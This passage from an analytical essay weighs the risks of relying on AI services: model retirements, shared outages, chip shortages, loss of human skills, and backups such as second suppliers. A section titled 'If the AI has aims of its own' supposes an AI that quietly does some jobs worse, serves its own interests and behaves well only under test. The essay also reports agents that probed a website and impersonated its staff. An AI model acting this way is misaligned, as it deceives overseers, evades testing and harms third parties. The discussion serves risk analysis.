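These changes can be reasonable. Computers running an old model for a few people can't also run a new one for many, and without limits a few heavy users could slow the service for everyone else. Still, the company decides, and users who preferred the old arrangement have to adapt.

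### What do providers need?

AI companies use their own models to write software, which gives them a reason to keep good models running. But this does little for customers who rely on an old model that the company's staff no longer use.

The companies also need customers, though they can usually do without any one of them. The protests over GPT-4o worked in August 2025, just after OpenAI removed it. By February, too few people were using it to have much influence. Larger customers get better terms. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* lets businesses and universities keep using some older models for a limited time while they adapt.

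People who use ChatGPT for free have less leverage over OpenAI than paying customers do. In February 2026, OpenAI added advertising to the free plan and to Go, a cheap paid plan, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026). Advertising gives the company a reason to keep serving these users, but also a reason to please advertisers. OpenAI has said that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, but users would find this hard to check.

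### Are the rivals independent?

Competition makes it difficult to overcharge for ordinary AI work. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the price of using a language model at a given level of performance may be falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. It also cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer falls 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. The rate depends on the task, but all of these declines are very fast.

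People can also run some models themselves. Anyone can download Amazon's Ergo or Mistral's Large 4, for example, though large models need expensive computers. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the most capable models.

Being able to download a model limits what a provider can charge, even to someone with no skill left. Suppose the latest model is worth 100 to a customer, while an older, downloaded model is worth 70 and costs 5 to run. The customer gains 65 from the downloaded model, so the provider can charge at most 35 for the latest one. But a company whose competitors all use the latest model may not feel free to choose the older one, and the provider can then charge it more.

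Competing AI services protect users less if they can all fail together. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. OpenAI reported a routing error that lasted 34 minutes, followed by a second period of errors. Anthropic mentioned only an infrastructure issue. Some of Grok's services were disrupted for about three and a half hours. Its maker, SpaceXAI, confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing centre, which also affected companies it called "compute partners". Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed a common cause.

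The overlap could be a coincidence, but that would be surprising. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?* counts about 22.5 hours of ChatGPT downtime in the year to that day, or 0.26% of the time. If two services each failed this often and independently, they would be down together for about three and a half minutes a year. A single half-hour overlap would equal more than eight years of expected shared downtime.

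The failures could be connected even if the services had no fault in common. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026) suggests that people leaving one broken service may have overloaded the next. It also points out that rival assistants run on the same few cloud platforms, and customers can't reliably check whether two subscriptions depend on the same equipment.

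The shortage of chips is another weakness that AI providers share. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026. If a large provider failed for a month, its rivals might not have enough computers to take on all its customers. A company can avoid this problem by running a downloaded model on its own machines, if it already has them.

### Getting by without it

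We know little about what people do when AI stops working. During the September outage, more than 35,000 people in the United States and 2,800 in India reported problems with ChatGPT, according to *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026). Some joked about going outside. Claude users could sometimes switch from Opus, which had stopped working, to Sonnet, which had not. We can't tell from these accounts how many people did the work themselves, or how well they did it.

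The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is better documented. Most agencies had to stop using Claude at once, but the Pentagon got six months because Claude was already part of military systems. Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) reports that replacing Anthropic's tools could take several months or longer. That estimate is for switching to another AI. Going back to doing the work without AI could take even longer if the people who used to do it had left.

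An outsourcing specialist gives a similar warning in an opinion piece for ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems. He argues that organisations that give up their in-house skills may find it extremely expensive, and sometimes practically impossible, to bring the work back. His warning is based on long experience and not on a study, but it fits what happened with Fogbank.

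Keeping up a skill may not be enough to make dependence on AI safe, because people also need the means to use it. Hanna and Muldowney report in *Why is Everything Breaking?* that a Microsoft outage in November 2026 left 430 million people unable to work for a day. These people still knew how to write reports and add up figures, but they could not get at their documents and tools.

### Noticing when the work gets worse

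Losing a skill also makes people worse at checking an AI's work. A translator notices a wrong word because she knows which word she would have chosen, and a doctor questions a diagnosis because he has thought of another.

Weak checking also makes a gradual decline in an AI's performance harder to spot. Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake in 2% of cases. An expert catches 80% of the mistakes, and someone out of practice catches 30%. In 1,000 cases, the expert finds 16 mistakes and the other person finds 6. If the AI starts making twice as many, they find 32 and 12. The expert can be fairly confident that something has changed, but a rise from 6 to 12 could easily be chance. Meanwhile, the less skilled person misses 28 mistakes, up from 14.

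People who keep a skill may still miss AI's faults, because those faults can become harder to see. Epoch AI reports that American adults correctly identified images from early versions of Midjourney, an image generator, about 71% of the time. For images from models released since 2025, the figure was 54%, which is close to guessing.

But people can often check work they could not do. Someone who can't program can see whether an app does what they asked, although they may miss a security hole. Customers can also rely on independent testers, though the testers themselves need the skill. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that led its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own work and found that none met the standard it expects of employees.

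### If the AI has aims of its own

A self-interested AI system could keep working but do some jobs slightly badly or recommend whatever served its interests. People who had lost the skill to do those jobs would be the least likely to notice. Competition and testing would protect people less from such a system than from a greedy company, because the system might behave well whenever it detected a test, and a rival provider's system might have the same faults if developers had trained both in similar ways.

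Dependence would also make it harder to switch the system off. A hospital that could work without its AI could stop using it at the first sign of trouble, but one that would have to send patients home would probably wait for stronger evidence.

This can happen without the AI planning it. GPT-4o was known for pleasing people, and users who had grown attached to it kept it available for another six months. If attachment protects a model from retirement, models that encourage attachment will tend to last longer, whether or not they are good for their users.

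There seems to be no documented case of an AI system deliberately exploiting people's dependence on it. But AI systems do sometimes act against the interests of people who never agreed to deal with them. Epoch AI describes three incidents in October 2026 in which agents that another company was evaluating probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. The agents accessed no private data. Such incidents are a reason to keep the ability to stop an AI system, even one sold by a trustworthy company.

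### Calculators and tap water

People already depend on many things that they could not replace, and most people don't worry about it. The table applies the six questions to two of these things, using the water supply in England as the example.

| Question | Calculator | Tap water |
|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier withhold it? | Not once it has sold the calculator | Yes, but the law forbids cutting off a home over unpaid bills |
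| Does the supplier need it too? | This hardly matters after the sale | Yes, its staff drink from the same pipes |
| Are there independent suppliers? | Many | Only one company in most places, though shops sell bottled water |
| Does the supplier need this customer? | This hardly matters after the sale | Not any one household |
| Can people manage without it in time? | Yes, but slowly | Not for long |
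| Can people notice if it gets worse? | Usually, with a rough estimate or a second calculator | Often not, so laboratories test it |

A calculator is safe to depend on mainly because its maker no longer controls it once it is sold. Park and colleagues also consider calculators safe, but because school mathematics scores fell by less than their model predicted. This is a weaker reason, since the scores are weak evidence about calculators in particular.

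Tap water does badly on several of the questions. People accept it because rules and inspections make up for what customers can't do themselves, so those safeguards have to work. In Flint, Michigan, officials changed the city's water source in 2014 to save money, and the new water drew lead out of the pipes. Residents complained about the colour and smell, but they couldn't taste the lead. Officials kept insisting the water was safe until outside scientists tested it and a local doctor found lead in children's blood.

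Nobody can take back a downloaded model or a calculator, but the model's mistakes are much harder to catch. People who rent AI rely on a supplier, as they do for tap water, but no law stops the AI supplier from cutting them off.

### Is it worth keeping the skill?

For many skills, practising just to cover AI outages probably isn't worth the time. If the 22.5 hours of ChatGPT outages came at random times, only about five of them would fall within a 2,000-hour working year. Two hours of practice a week would take about 100 hours a year, 20 times as long as waiting for the outages to end, and most people have other work they can do while they wait. They could spend those 100 hours learning something that AI can't do, or at home with their families.

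That argument assumes that all hours matter equally and that AI outages are always short. Five hours without anyone who can read a scan could kill a patient, and a political dispute could cut off access to AI for months. The argument also leaves out checking AI's work, which people need to do every day, not only in emergencies. And each employer may reasonably expect to hire experts from somewhere else in a crisis, but that plan fails if every employer has made the same decision.

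The skills most worth keeping are those where a delay in getting the work done would be dangerous, where only someone with the skill can spot bad work, or where almost nobody else still has the skill. Reading emergency scans meets the first two conditions, so it is more worth keeping than formatting a bibliography, which meets none.

Regular practice without AI adds proportionally more to people's working hours as AI improves. If AI makes a job *k* times as fast and people do a fraction *f* of their jobs without it, the total time rises by *f*(*k* − 1) relative to using AI for every job. A rule that people must do 20% of their work unaided therefore adds 40% to their hours if AI makes them three times as fast, and 180% if it makes them ten times as fast. In the simulations by Park and colleagues, people kept nearly twice as much skill under a rule like this as they did without it, but they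 still lost more than half of their initial skill. Short exercises outside normal work may preserve more skill for the time they take.

Airlines have faced this problem for decades. Park and colleagues say that airline pilots may fly by hand for only 5 to 15 minutes per flight. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to encourage more manual flying when conditions allowed. But in the simulator studies that Park and colleagues cite, pilots had mostly kept their hand-flying skills and had become worse at the thinking that automation normally does for them, such as keeping track of the flight. Practice therefore needs to include the decisions that AI has taken over as well as the physical part of the job. For example, people who write with AI will not maintain their ability to construct an argument by correcting its commas.

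### A few people in practice

An organisation can avoid most of this loss by having only some of its people practise without AI. Suppose AI lets the 20 radiologists in the earlier example read scans twice as fast. If all 20 work without it for one day a week, the hospital loses 10% of its capacity. If only two do, it loses 1%. But if one of those two resigns, the hospital loses half its reserve.

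Those two radiologists could also check the AI. If they read a random sample of scans before seeing its answers, the hospital would find out whether the AI was making more mistakes, and they would get their practice from work that was useful anyway. This seems like the most efficient way to deal with both problems, although nobody appears to have measured how many people or scans it would take.

A profession could do the same across many employers. Each hospital has a reason to let the others pay, so a health service or professional body might have to cover the expense.

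### A second supplier and time to move

Keeping a second AI supplier is often cheaper than keeping a skill. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from the Pentagon's decision because it did not depend on any single company's language models for any part of its work. This was a forecast, and Lockheed had good reason to sound prepared, but it shows that a large customer can plan for the loss of a supplier.

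A second AI subscription is of little use if nobody has tried working with it. Staff learn how to get good results from a particular model, and their instructions may not work as well on another. A firm that switched for one day every few months would discover such problems before an emergency. It should also keep its own copies of the documents it gives the AI and the examples it used for fine-tuning. It can't move a fine-tuned closed model to another provider, but it can use the examples to fine-tune a new one.

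The law can make it easier to switch providers. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers move their data to a rival. Similar rules could require AI providers to give longer notice before they retire a model, or to tell customers which clouds they rely on. Longer notice would keep old models on chips that could be running new ones, which would probably mean higher prices or tighter usage limits for everyone. It therefore makes more sense for hospitals than for people who just prefer an old model's style.

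Duties on companies would not have prevented the cut-off in June 2026, because a government ordered it. The same government had given itself time to phase out Claude, requiring Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months to allow what the law firm Goodwin (2026) describes as a seamless transition. President Trump threatened the company with criminal consequences if it did not help. Anthropic's customers got no notice of the June cut-off.

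Anthropic wants the law to set out a transparent process, based on technical evidence, for blocking unsafe models. It has an obvious commercial interest in this, but so do its customers, who could use the process to explain what they would lose if a model were blocked. A government could not always wait to hear from them, because a few weeks' notice about a dangerous model would give people a few weeks to misuse it. In those cases, customers would still need a substitute that could take over the work the same day.
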